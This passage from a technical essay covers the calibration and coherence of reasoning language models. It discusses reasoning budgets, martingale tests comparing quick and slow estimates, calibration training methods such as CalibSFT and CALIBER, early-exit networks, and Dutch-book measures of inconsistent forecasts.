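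To find a real change in calibration, researchers would have to compare questions on which the model is equally accurate at both budgets. If accuracy stays at 60% but confidence rises from 63% to 75% at the larger budget, the extra reasoning has inflated the model's confidence.

Something similar may explain part of the large improvement in calibration that Zeng and colleagues found on AIME, where Qwen2.5 got 9.7% of the problems right and R1-Distill-Qwen got 65.7%. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence was their accuracy plus their ECE, or about 85% for Qwen2.5 and 90% for R1-Distill-Qwen. So the ECE could have fallen by two-thirds without any fall in confidence.

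Calibration error also depends on how hard the test is. Scale AI points out that most leading models did badly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, so a model could lower its calibration error there just by stating lower confidence on average. Doing the same on an easy test would raise the error. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 got 98% of SAT reading questions right but averaged only 76% confidence.

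On LifeEval, overconfidence grew more slowly with difficulty in reasoning models than in chat models, by 1.7 points rather than 7.3 for every ten-point increase in difficulty. Memorization may explain some of this difference. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check responses for signs that models had memorized the US life tables. They found strong evidence in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none in those from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was still well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.040, so memorization probably isn't the full explanation.

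### How training sets the level of confidence

Confidence may respond weakly to difficulty because the model was never trained to use the whole scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three small models. In each model, fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence. The paper calls this starting distribution a confidence prior.

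The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded both accuracy and calibration:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer earns −0.90 at 95% confidence but only −0.04 at 20%, so the model ought to learn to be less confident when it is wrong. However, this kind of training can only reinforce what the model already tries:

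push towards a confidence value = how often the model states it × (its expected reward − the average reward)

If the model states 20% in one response out of a hundred, training moves it very little towards that value, even when 20% would earn a much better reward.

During training, expected calibration error (ECE) fell but AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted between a few confidence values it used often, without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

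CalibSFT, the paper's remedy, teaches the model to use a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response then gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one, and the targets still average 0.6, the success rate. The researchers draw equal numbers of examples for each target value, and they train the model to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right.

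Using CalibSFT before reinforcement learning lowered the final average ECE from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on general questions, and raised accuracy slightly. On the 2026 AIME problems, it lowered ECE at every token budget tested, including from 22.7% to 11.0% at 10,000 tokens. Two studies could therefore give models of the same size the same reasoning budget and find calibration errors that differ by a factor of two if the models were trained differently.

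Training for accuracy alone has less consistent effects. Zeng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for reasoning usually improved calibration. But in the CalibSFT study, rewarding only right answers lowered the ECE slightly on mathematics, from 34.4% to 31.5%, and raised it on general questions, from 46.9% to 51.5%. Comparisons between reasoning models and non-reasoning ones also reflect these training effects.

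### Evidence from newer models

Developers have started to publish more about how effort affects performance. In its system card for the preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows performance as a curve across effort levels. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, which cover most use, and capability evaluations at maximum effort. A calibration curve across effort levels would be more useful here than a measurement at either extreme, since someone asking linked questions may get answers produced at several effort levels.

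Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares models on factual questions answered without outside sources. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar change in some models at higher effort, but this comparison is between different models, so it isn't evidence about reasoning budgets.

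Newer models are still overconfident on some tasks. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents estimate causal effects from data, reports that GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true value only 46% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether more effort would have helped. The AIME test of CalibSFT measures calibration at several budgets, but in a model with only eight billion parameters.

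### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would ask one model every question at several reasoning budgets, in random order and in separate conversations, and score every answer. The questions would include recall, problem-solving and forecasts, and cover a wide range of difficulty. Researchers would record the model's stated confidence, the agreement among its sampled answers and, where available, its token probabilities.

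With most commercial models, researchers can only assign an effort setting. They should then compare answers by that setting, because sorting answers by the number of tokens used would confuse the effect of reasoning length with the effect of question difficulty.

Missing answers aren't random, as DeepSeek-Reasoner's low-effort results showed in the study by Hobor and colleagues, so scoring has to include every question. Researchers could leave room for a final answer after the reasoning stops and require a best guess with a confidence level. They would then count any answer still missing as wrong and report it separately.

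The explanations then predict different results on the same questions.

| If more reasoning... | Expected result |
|---|---|
| makes confidence more accurate | confidence falls on answers that stay wrong and holds or rises on answers that stay right |
| inflates confidence | confidence rises even on answers that stay wrong |
| changes little | confidence and accuracy both stay about the same |
| changes only accuracy | the overconfidence gap changes, but confidence is the same wherever accuracy is equal |

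The first two rows refer to answers that stay wrong, since the full set of wrong answers changes with the budget. As accuracy rises, the easier questions drop out of the full set, and average confidence on the rest can fall even if the model's confidence on each question stays the same.

*The Price of Thinking* (2026) compares effort settings on 30 tasks and analyses the results in a suitable way. It averages repeated attempts at each task, then compares the settings task by task. The averaging matters because five attempts at each of 30 tasks are not 150 independent results. To estimate the uncertainty, the paper repeats the comparison 10,000 times, each time on 30 tasks drawn at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed.

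The experiment would also need many questions. Suppose a larger budget corrects 10% of the answers and spoils another 5%, for a net gain of five points in accuracy. With 30 questions, the standard error of that gain is about seven points, so the experiment could easily miss it. With 1,500 questions, it is about one point.

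## How a quick estimate should relate to a slow one

To interpret an experiment like this, researchers need to know how a slow estimate would differ from a quick one if both were sound. Suppose the hospital's finance director asks whether the bill will pass and gets a quick 60%, then asks again with a far larger reasoning budget. The slow answer might reasonably be 90% or 30%, since extra reasoning is of little use if it can never change the estimate. But the quick 60% limits what the slow answer should be on average.

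### The average change and the gain in accuracy

Let q be the quick estimate, s the slow estimate and y the outcome, which is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose that both estimates are calibrated and that the slow one uses q and all the information q was based on. Now consider all the bills for which the model's quick estimate was 60%.

1. The quick estimate is calibrated, so 60% of these bills pass.
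2. The slow estimate is calibrated and takes account of q, so its average over these bills equals the share that pass.
3. The average slow estimate is therefore also 60%.

The same argument works for any other quick estimate, which gives the martingale property:

average of s, given q = q

A single bill that moves from 60% to 90% doesn't break this rule. But if the slow estimates for these bills averaged 75%, either one of the two sets of estimates would be miscalibrated or the slow ones would have left out information used in the quick ones. The director could notice the problem before any votes, but she would need the results to tell which estimates caused it.

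The same assumptions show how much the slow estimate should improve the Brier score. The error of the quick estimate has two parts:

q − y = (q − s) + (s − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over many questions gives

average of (q − y)² = average of (s − q)² + average of (s − y)² + 2 × average of (q − s)(s − y)

The last term is zero. Among questions with the same q and the same s, the difference q − s is fixed, and s − y averages zero because the slow estimate is calibrated. So

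quick Brier score − slow Brier score = mean squared change

Suppose slower thinking changes a quick estimate of 60% to 90% for half of the bills and 30% for the other half. The average is still 60%. The quick estimate's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The slow estimates score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first half and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second, which average 0.15. Every estimate moved by 0.3, so the mean squared change is 0.09, which equals the improvement in the score (0.24 − 0.15).

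Longer reasoning can't improve forecasts much if it barely changes them. When the slow estimate is calibrated and differs from the quick one by five points, the Brier score improves by 0.0025 on average. This holds even if the quick estimate isn't calibrated. If the quick estimate is badly wrong, the slow one will differ from it by more, and the score will improve by more.

If both estimates are calibrated, they can also be compared without knowing the outcomes. The expected Brier score of a calibrated probability p is p(1 − p), which measures its uncertainty, so the mean squared change from the quick estimate to the slow one should equal the average fall in uncertainty. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses this equality to test whether people update their beliefs rationally. It subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the squared change and checks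 whether the difference, called excess movement, averages zero.

For example, a model that always went from 60% to 80% would have a squared movement of 0.04. Its uncertainty would fall from 0.24 to 0.16, a drop of 0.08, so its excess movement would be −0.04. The model would have become more certain than such a small movement could justify. Researchers could run this test on pairs of quick and slow forecasts before the events happen.

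### When confidence should rise

In the example with 90% and 30%, the model's confidence in its favoured answer goes up in both cases. At first it favours passing with 60% confidence. Later it favours passing with 90% confidence for half of the bills and failing with 70% confidence for the rest, so its average confidence is 80%. Its accuracy also rises from 60% to 80%, so the extra confidence is justified. A study that finds only that models become more confident as they reason hasn't shown that they become overconfident.

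Welch and colleagues' finding that confidence in the eventual answer grew almost equally for right and wrong answers is also weaker evidence than it seems. The model in the example is perfectly calibrated, but its probability for the eventual answer rises from 60% to 90% when that answer is "pass" and from 40% to 70% when it is "fail". Both are 30-point rises, whether the answer turns out right or wrong. Their finding that reasoning usually worsened the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities doesn't have this problem.

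In the example, the model keeps its first answer for the bills that move to 90%, and 90% of those answers are right. If models behaved this way, reasoning would improve calibration on unchanged answers. But when Fu and colleagues compared questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, they found that reasoning made calibration worse.

### Testing for predictable drift

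Following one fixed statement, such as "the bill will pass", avoids the rise that comes from switching to a new favourite. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, did this to find out whether a model's first estimate predicts how its estimate will change. They fitted a straight line to many questions:

s − q = M × q + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If the martingale property holds, M should be zero apart from sampling error. A positive M means that higher starting probabilities tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones. The researchers call this belief entrenchment. One would expect it under Hiremath and Hiremath's commitment model, in which a chain of thought favours the hypothesis it started from.

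The researchers used three kinds of questions: events from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, either reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. They had no system prompt, a prompt that encouraged critical thinking, or a prompt that told them to argue only for what they already believed.

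With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on opinions. These figures are for a single reasoning step. If two forecasts start at 30% and 70%, a score of 0.037 widens the gap by about 1.5 points in one step. If the same slope held for ten steps, the gap would grow from 40 points to about 58.

Asking for critical thinking barely helped, lowering the average score across all question types and both reasoning methods from 0.075 to 0.072. Debate did better on forecasts, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, showed less entrenchment than the others, but He and colleagues didn't study such training systematically or vary the reasoning budget.

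Higher scores were associated with worse forecasts. When the score was near zero, the Brier score was slightly below 0.25, which is the result of always answering 50%. When the score was about 0.04, the Brier score was above 0.25. The association remained after the researchers controlled for the model, prompt, reasoning method and type of question, but it is only a correlation, and they say they did not demonstrate it for paper decisions.

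### What the score can miss

The probabilities in this study came from GPT-4o, which read other models' reasoning and gave its own estimate after each step. The score may therefore partly measure how easily GPT-4o is persuaded. Its ratings correlated well with those of three other models (0.75 to 0.78) and two people (0.72 and 0.88), though each person rated only about 20 problems.

Agreement between judges doesn't rule out an error they share. Under the instructions, the judge sees all the steps at once, so the end of the argument could influence its rating of the beginning. Suppose the true estimate starts at 60% and moves to either 90% or 30%, but a judge who has seen the conclusions rates the starting points at 63% and 57%, respectively. The 63% start is then always followed by a rise and the 57% start by a fall, so the score would be strongly positive even though the true estimates show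 no drift.

Random error in the first estimate has the opposite effect. If the first rating is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like a correction. With no true drift and independent errors,

M = −(variance of the error) ÷ (variance of the true first estimates + variance of the error)

If the true first estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points and the error has a standard deviation of 5 points, M is −0.0025 ÷ 0.0425, or about −0.06. That is large enough to hide an entrenchment of the size the study found on forecasts. Because random error lowers M, it can't by itself explain the positive scores and may have made them too small. A judge who looks ahead would make them too large. Researchers could prevent the judge from looking ahead by showing one step at a time, and could reduce the random error by averaging several ratings of the starting point.

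The name "entrenchment" can also mislead, because the slope doesn't reflect the constant in the equation. If an 80% estimate falls to 78% and a 20% estimate falls to 12%, M is 0.1, even though the 80% estimate moved towards the middle.

A score of zero doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound. If every estimate rose by ten points, the slope would be zero but the martingale property would fail. Reasoning can also satisfy the full property and still be useless, which can only be detected by comparing the estimates with outcomes. Suppose the model tosses a coin to decide whether to move from 60% to 90% or to 30%. The average stays at 60% and the excess movement is zero, but the changes contain no information about the votes. The Brier score therefore gets worse by 0.09, from 0.24 to 0.33, whereas informative changes of the same size would have improved it to 0.15.

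### Training confidence before and after reasoning

A model's confidence before it reasons can refer to the answer it favours now or to the answer it will give after reasoning. In the example, it is 60% confident that the first is right and 80% confident that the second will be. The 80% figure should stay the same on average after reasoning, since it rises to 90% for half of the bills and falls to 70% for the other half.

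*CALIBER*, from the AI company Cohere's research lab, trains models to state the second kind of confidence before reasoning and then to judge the answer they actually reached. During training, the model attempts each question 32 times. If 24 attempts succeed, the target for confidence before reasoning is 24 ÷ 32 = 0.75 on every attempt. The target afterwards is 1 for each of the 24 right answers and 0 for each of the 8 wrong ones. Each estimate earns a reward of

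1 − (confidence − target)²

The model also earns a reward for a right answer, so it can't do well just by failing with low confidence. If it can't tell its successes from its failures, its best confidence after reasoning is 0.75 on every attempt. If it can, its confidence should be above 0.75 on some attempts and below on others, but still average 0.75. A model that learned both targets perfectly would therefore satisfy the martingale property.

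The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on math problems with numerical answers. They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods that train only one confidence estimate. Each cell of the table gives the ECE for the best of these earlier methods on those questions, followed by the ECE for CALIBER. All the figures are for confidence after reasoning except the 0.023, which comes from a method in which the model gives its confidence only before reasoning.

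| Questions | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.059; 0.028 | 0.023; 0.022 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.127; 0.093 | 0.090; 0.025 |
| TriviaQA, facts | 0.121; 0.082 | 0.119; 0.111 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 0.464; 0.296 | 0.374; 0.399 |

CALIBER did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The near-tie on mathematics for the 30B model makes the earlier method look better than it was. That method gave almost the same confidence to every answer, and its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER.

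In another test, the researchers swapped the two targets. This raised the ECE in seven of eight cases. The exception was the 7B model on mathematics, where the ECE fell from 0.028 to 0.024. Most of the harm probably comes from the confidence after reasoning. Before reasoning, both targets average 0.75 in the example, so using single results as targets only adds noise. After reasoning, a target of 0.75 on every attempt teaches the model to ignore signs that a particular attempt has failed.

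One mathematics problem shows how such signs can help. A person catches the flu, and after two rounds of infection 196 people have it. The task is to find how many people each infected person infects per round. The model started with 80% confidence, but it set up the wrong equation and got about 13.5, which isn't a whole number. It guessed 14, when the right answer is 13, and lowered its confidence to 30%.

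*CALIBER* reports average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting these averages by accuracy gives a rough test of the martingale property.

| Model and questions | Confidence before | Confidence after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| 7B, GPQA | 52% | 43% | 38% |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 59% | 71% | 63% |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 37% | 35% | 5% |
| 30B, mathematics | 93% | 83% | 82% |
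| 30B, GPQA | 89% | 59% | 58% |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 89% | 68% | 57% |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 88% | 45% | 5% |

The 7B model comes close to the property on mathematics, but the 30B model doesn't on any set. The 30B model starts with about 90% confidence whether the questions are easy or nearly impossible for it, then predictably becomes less confident. On GPQA, its average confidence before reasoning was 89.0% on questions it went on to get right and 88.8% on those it got wrong. The researchers suggest using the change between the two estimates to show how reasoning affected the model's uncertainty on each question, but when the first estimate hardly varies, the change adds almost no information beyond the second estimate.

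The slow estimate isn't always better. On TriviaQA, the 7B model's average confidence was four points below its accuracy before reasoning and eight points above it afterwards. On SimpleQA, its average confidence was nearly the same before and after reasoning, so it came close to the martingale property on average, but both averages were about 30 points too high.

On mathematics, the 7B model's confidence rose by 5 points on average for right answers and fell by 8 for wrong ones. The 30B model's confidence fell by 7 points for right answers and 27 for wrong ones. The reasoning therefore helped both models detect mistakes, even though the 30B model's first estimate was poor.

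### Networks that answer at several depths

Researchers faced a similar problem with early-exit networks before reasoning models existed. These neural networks have outputs at several depths, so they can answer after a few layers or keep computing and answer later. A car's vision system might stop early on a busy street, where it has to react fast, and use the whole network on an empty road.

*Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined an image classifier of this type on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The classifier's accuracy rose from each exit to the next, but for about 25% of the pictures, the probability it gave the true category fell by at least 50 percentage points between an earlier exit and a later one. For one picture, that probability was about 75% at the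 second exit, near zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the last.

Jazbec and colleagues wanted conditional monotonicity, which means that the probability of the true category never falls for any picture. Their method multiplies the scores from all the exits so far:

probability of a category ∝ product of max(score at exit i, 0)^wᵢ

The weights wᵢ give later exits more influence. If a category has a negative score at any exit, its product is zero, so it is permanently eliminated and the probability concentrates on the remaining categories. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the probability of the true category did not fall by more than one percentage point for any test picture. On CIFAR-100, the share of pictures that the network classified correctly at one exit and wrongly at a later one fell from about 30% to 13%. But the share it got wrong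 at every exit rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, because a mistaken early exit could eliminate the right category.

This method also makes the network underconfident at the early exits, where many categories are still possible. Its certainty then grows steadily with computation, which conflicts with the martingale property if the growth is predictable. If a network gives its leading category 20% at an exit where that category is right 60% of the time, its confidence should already be 60%. The researchers found that the method worsened the ECE at early exits, and that retraining the network mostly fixed this but somewhat reduced accuracy and monotonicity.

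A calibrated forecaster becomes more certain on average, since the mean squared change in its forecast equals the average fall in its uncertainty. But it can become less certain in a particular case. A forecast of 90% could become 95% in eight cases out of nine and 50% in the ninth, which averages 90%.

Conditional monotonicity is much more demanding, because it requires that the true answer never lose probability. If the estimated chance that a bill passes drops from 60% to 30%, the bill must then fail, so a calibrated estimate would have been 0% rather than 30%. A calibrated forecaster can therefore satisfy this condition only if each new step either rules an answer out or leaves its probability at least as high as before. Some puzzles work like this, because each step of deduction eliminates an option, but forecasts about bills don't, so good reasoning about them must sometimes make the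 true outcome look less likely. In the example with 90% and 30%, this happens for 20% of the bills.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a sequence of answers that a language model generates to the same question. Under this property, the model's average future belief, given the question and the answers so far, should equal its present belief. If this holds, the beliefs must eventually settle at a limit, and the range of possible limits measures the model's uncertainty. A model can therefore settle on a belief after long reasoning without violating the property, provided nobody could have predicted at the start which way its belief would move.

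### Sets that only shrink

A network can give a prediction set, a list of answers that should include the true one 95% of the time, instead of a single probability. With standard methods, an answer can leave the set at one exit (a point where the network can stop early) and return at the next, which makes it risky to act on an early set. Keeping only the answers that appear in every set so far prevents this, but it loses the true answer if any one set misses it. If five 95% sets miss independently, the true answer is in all five only 77% of the time.

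Jazbec, Forré and colleagues (2023) used a martingale to solve this problem in *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets*. For each possible answer, their method keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes at every exit. The true answer's score should stay the same on average. The method removes an answer when its score exceeds 20. A non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the true answer has at least a 95% chance of remaining through every exit.

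Calculating the exact score requires a network that has already learned the true answer to the question. Jazbec and colleagues instead use the network trained without that answer, which weakens the guarantee. This approximation works best when one more example would hardly change the network, as with a large training set and a familiar kind of question. In their tests on images, the sets never regained an answer they had dropped and still usually contained the true answer, but they were up to about twice as large as those from standard methods.

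With this method, the finance director would first get a wide range, such as a 20–90% chance that a court blocks the law, which could only narrow as the system reasoned further. She could act on the early range knowing that later ones would stay within it. But she would give up some precision, and the method would need adapting to a language model.

### Reasoning without new evidence

The argument for the martingale property is easiest to accept when the slow estimate uses new information, such as a search result. A language model that only reasons for longer gets no new information about the world. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a rational person already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs.

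*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012, reprinted from 1967) describes a problem with betting on a remote digit of π. To follow the theory of personal probability fully, a person would have to compute the digit before betting, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Under a more realistic theory, they can give each possible digit a 10% chance until they have computed the answer. The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic probabilities". For example, a chess player's estimate of winning can change during analysis while the position on the board stays the same.

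The martingale property can hold for these probabilities too. Suppose someone has to check four cases to find out whether a logical formula is always true. They start out 60% confident that it is, and they assume that if it isn't, it fails in exactly one case, with each case equally likely.

| Cases checked, all true so far | Probability that the formula is always true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 67% |
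| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 100% |

The property holds even though the probability rises after every successful check. Before the first check, there is a 90% chance that the probability will rise to 67% and a 10% chance that it will drop to zero, so its expected value is still 60%. Each result gives the reasoner evidence, even though logic had already determined it. If the formula fails only in the fourth case, the reasoner can rationally become more confident in the wrong answer three times before discovering the mistake.

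This example works because the reasoner knows exactly what the checks could show, but in most real problems nobody can list the possible results of further thought. *Logical Induction* (2016) addresses this harder case with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them day by day as it computes. The algorithm treats these probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices of a certain kind of statement kept rising, a trader could buy early and sell later, so the algorithm has to remove the pattern.

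The paper proves that such a reasoner's current probability comes to match the one it expects to have later, even if all it does in the meantime is think for longer. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which covers the same theory, explains that these reasoners don't expect their future beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction on balance. So the martingale property doesn't depend on unlimited computing power or on new evidence about the world.

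However, the theorem describes long-run behavior and doesn't guarantee how close the match will be after any given amount of computation. It also concerns the algorithm's expectations about itself, not the average change across questions that He and colleagues measured. Language models aren't logical inductors, so the theory gives no reason to assume they have the property, although it does give a reason to want it.

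A one-second estimate can't reflect everything that ten minutes of reasoning about precedents might reveal, and the martingale property doesn't require it to. But if a model's slow estimates average 75% for bills that it quickly gave a 60% chance of passing, a simple table of past answers is enough to predict the rise. If about 75% of those bills pass, the quick estimate should have been 75%. If only 60% pass, the extra reasoning made the slow estimates too high.

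## Whether answers to linked questions fit together

Asking a model the same question twice can show whether its estimate drifts in a predictable direction, and asking it several linked questions can show whether its answers are coherent. Neither check requires knowing the outcomes. Models often give incoherent answers even when every question gets the same settings, so unequal reasoning budgets can't be the only source of contradictions.

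### Betting against incoherent answers

Suppose the hospital's finance director asks both questions at the same effort setting, and the system still gives a 10% chance that the bill passes and an 18% chance that it passes and a court then blocks it. In the Dutch book argument, these probabilities are prices for tickets that pay $1 if the event happens. A bettor can therefore buy a ticket on the bill passing for 10 cents and sell a ticket on it passing and then being blocked for 18 cents.

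| Outcome | Ticket bought | Ticket sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill passes, court blocks it | +$0.90 | −$0.82 | +$0.08 |
| Bill passes, no court blocks it | +$0.90 | +$0.18 | +$1.08 |
| Bill doesn't pass | −$0.10 | +$0.18 | +$0.08 |

The bettor gains at least 8 cents whatever happens. A set of bets with this property is a Dutch book.

The argument also covers conditional questions. A bet that a court will block the law if the bill passes is cancelled if the bill fails, and the buyer gets the price back. In the earlier example, the model gave 60% for the bill passing, 30% for a court blocking it if it passes, and 28% for both. The bettor sells a ticket on both events for 28 cents, buys a conditional ticket for 30 cents, and pays 18 cents for a ticket that returns 30 cents if the bill passes.

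| Outcome | Both (sold) | Conditional (bought) | Bill passes (bought) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill passes, court blocks it | −72¢ | +70¢ | +12¢ | +10¢ |
| Bill passes, no court blocks it | +28¢ | −30¢ | +12¢ | +10¢ |
| Bill doesn't pass | +28¢ | 0 | −18¢ | +10¢ |

The profit is the difference between the stated 28% and the 18% that the product rule requires. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against it.

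### The distance to the nearest coherent set

Larger bets bring larger profits, so a measure of incoherence has to limit the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, cap the total at 1 and look for the bets with the best worst case:

arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. This is a linear program in which a computer looks for the largest t such that the profit is at least t in every outcome. In the first example, the bettor gained 8 cents with total stakes of $2, so the arbitrage profit is 0.04.

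The same number has a second meaning. If π is a probability distribution over the outcomes and (Mπ)ᵢ is the probability it gives to event i, then

arbitrage profit = min over π of [ max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ| ]

This is the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, measured as the largest change to any single probability. In the example, changing both the 10% and the 18% to 14% makes them coherent, so the distance is 4 points.

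The two forms are equal for the following reasons.

1. If the outcomes had distribution π, the expected profit would be Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ).
2. The profit in the worst outcome equals the lowest expected profit under any π, because an average can't fall below its smallest value.
3. The expression is linear in the bets and in π, so the maximum and minimum can swap places without changing the result (the minimax theorem).
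4. For a given π, the best use of the stake is to put it all on the event with the largest gap between (Mπ)ᵢ and pᵢ, which earns exactly that gap.

The arbitrage profit is smaller when a contradiction is spread over more answers. In one case in the study, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. The combined probability is 3.3 points higher than the sum of the other two, but changing each of the three answers by 1.1 points removes the discrepancy, so the arbitrage profit is about 0.011.

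### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar showed models a stock's returns for the previous 60 trading days, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked where the next day's return would fall. They divided the scale into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. The ranges combine into 14 events, such as "below −1" and "either below −1 or above 1". They asked each question in a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

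The experiments produced 365,100 answers from 15 models across 100 combinations of stock and date. The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, making the answers coherent would therefore require changing them by up to 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and up to 20 points for Mistral. Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

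The range is narrow partly because next-day returns are hard to predict. If the scaled returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who always stated that distribution's frequencies would score about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. The average Brier score also changes little when a single answer is bad. Moving one of 14 correct probabilities by 20 points raises it by only about 0.003 but creates an arbitrage profit of about 0.1. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures.

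Andrews and Sarkar left every model at its provider's default reasoning setting. Their comparison shows how much models differ, but not whether a larger reasoning budget would make any of them more coherent.

### What makes the conflicts worse

The researchers ran their other experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. In one, the model forecast two stocks. Adding 16 questions about both stocks at once, such as whether A falls below −1 while B rises above 1, increased the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024, which is more than the average of 0.0021 for a single stock.

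Adding questions can never lower the arbitrage profit, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Each set had four questions about one stock and four about both. In the linked sets, the four joint answers had to add up to one of the single-stock answers. In the dispersed sets, each joint question related to a different single-stock answer. The linked sets exposed more incoherence, with an arbitrage profit 0.0010 higher than in the dispersed sets. A similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

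Irrelevant remarks had a stronger effect and in some cases increased incoherence about tenfold. The researchers added notes in which the person requesting the forecast mentioned, for example, having drunk coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. Most of these notes made the answers significantly less coherent. Incoherence increased most with a note expressing optimism and with one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

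Adding the same remark to every question can make a model's answers contradict each other by moving them all in the same direction. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% probability and its opposite 60%. If a remark that mentions 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way towards that number, the answers become 43% and 61%, which sum to 104%.

Showing the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent. But telling it to count those returns itself, start from the resulting proportions and then adjust them using its own judgment made its answers much less coherent. A model that repeats this procedure for each question can miscount or adjust differently each time.

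### Ten checks on forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested earlier models on questions about real events. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, generated logically related ones, and asked the models each question separately. They checked the answers for consistency in ten ways, including whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 100%, whether paraphrases get the same answer, and whether conditional probabilities obey the product rule.

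They also measure a guaranteed profit, but against an automated market with logarithmic prices. If a model gives p to an event and r to its negation, then

violation = −2 log(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

Answers of 50% and 60% add up to 110% instead of 100%, which gives a violation of 0.010, the researchers' threshold for a failure. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but their violation is 0.057 because errors near 0% and 100% count for more in this measure. Both pairs score 0.05 on Andrews and Sarkar's measure.

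Less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Across all ten checks, the correlation between the average violation and the Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from the news. The product rule was the most informative check, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check was much less reliable, at 0.60 and −0.36. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check but fails the product rule, which requires an answer of 25% for the chance that two events both happen.

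These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and stronger models may be better at both tasks. They also don't show that making forecasts coherent would make them accurate. ArbitrageForecaster, the researchers' method for adjusting a model's answers, did not reliably improve accuracy.

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites and 52% of those from the news. It failed the paraphrase check about as often (56% and 53%). Its negation failures may therefore have had more to do with unstable answers to any reworded question than with the word "not".

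### How newer models do

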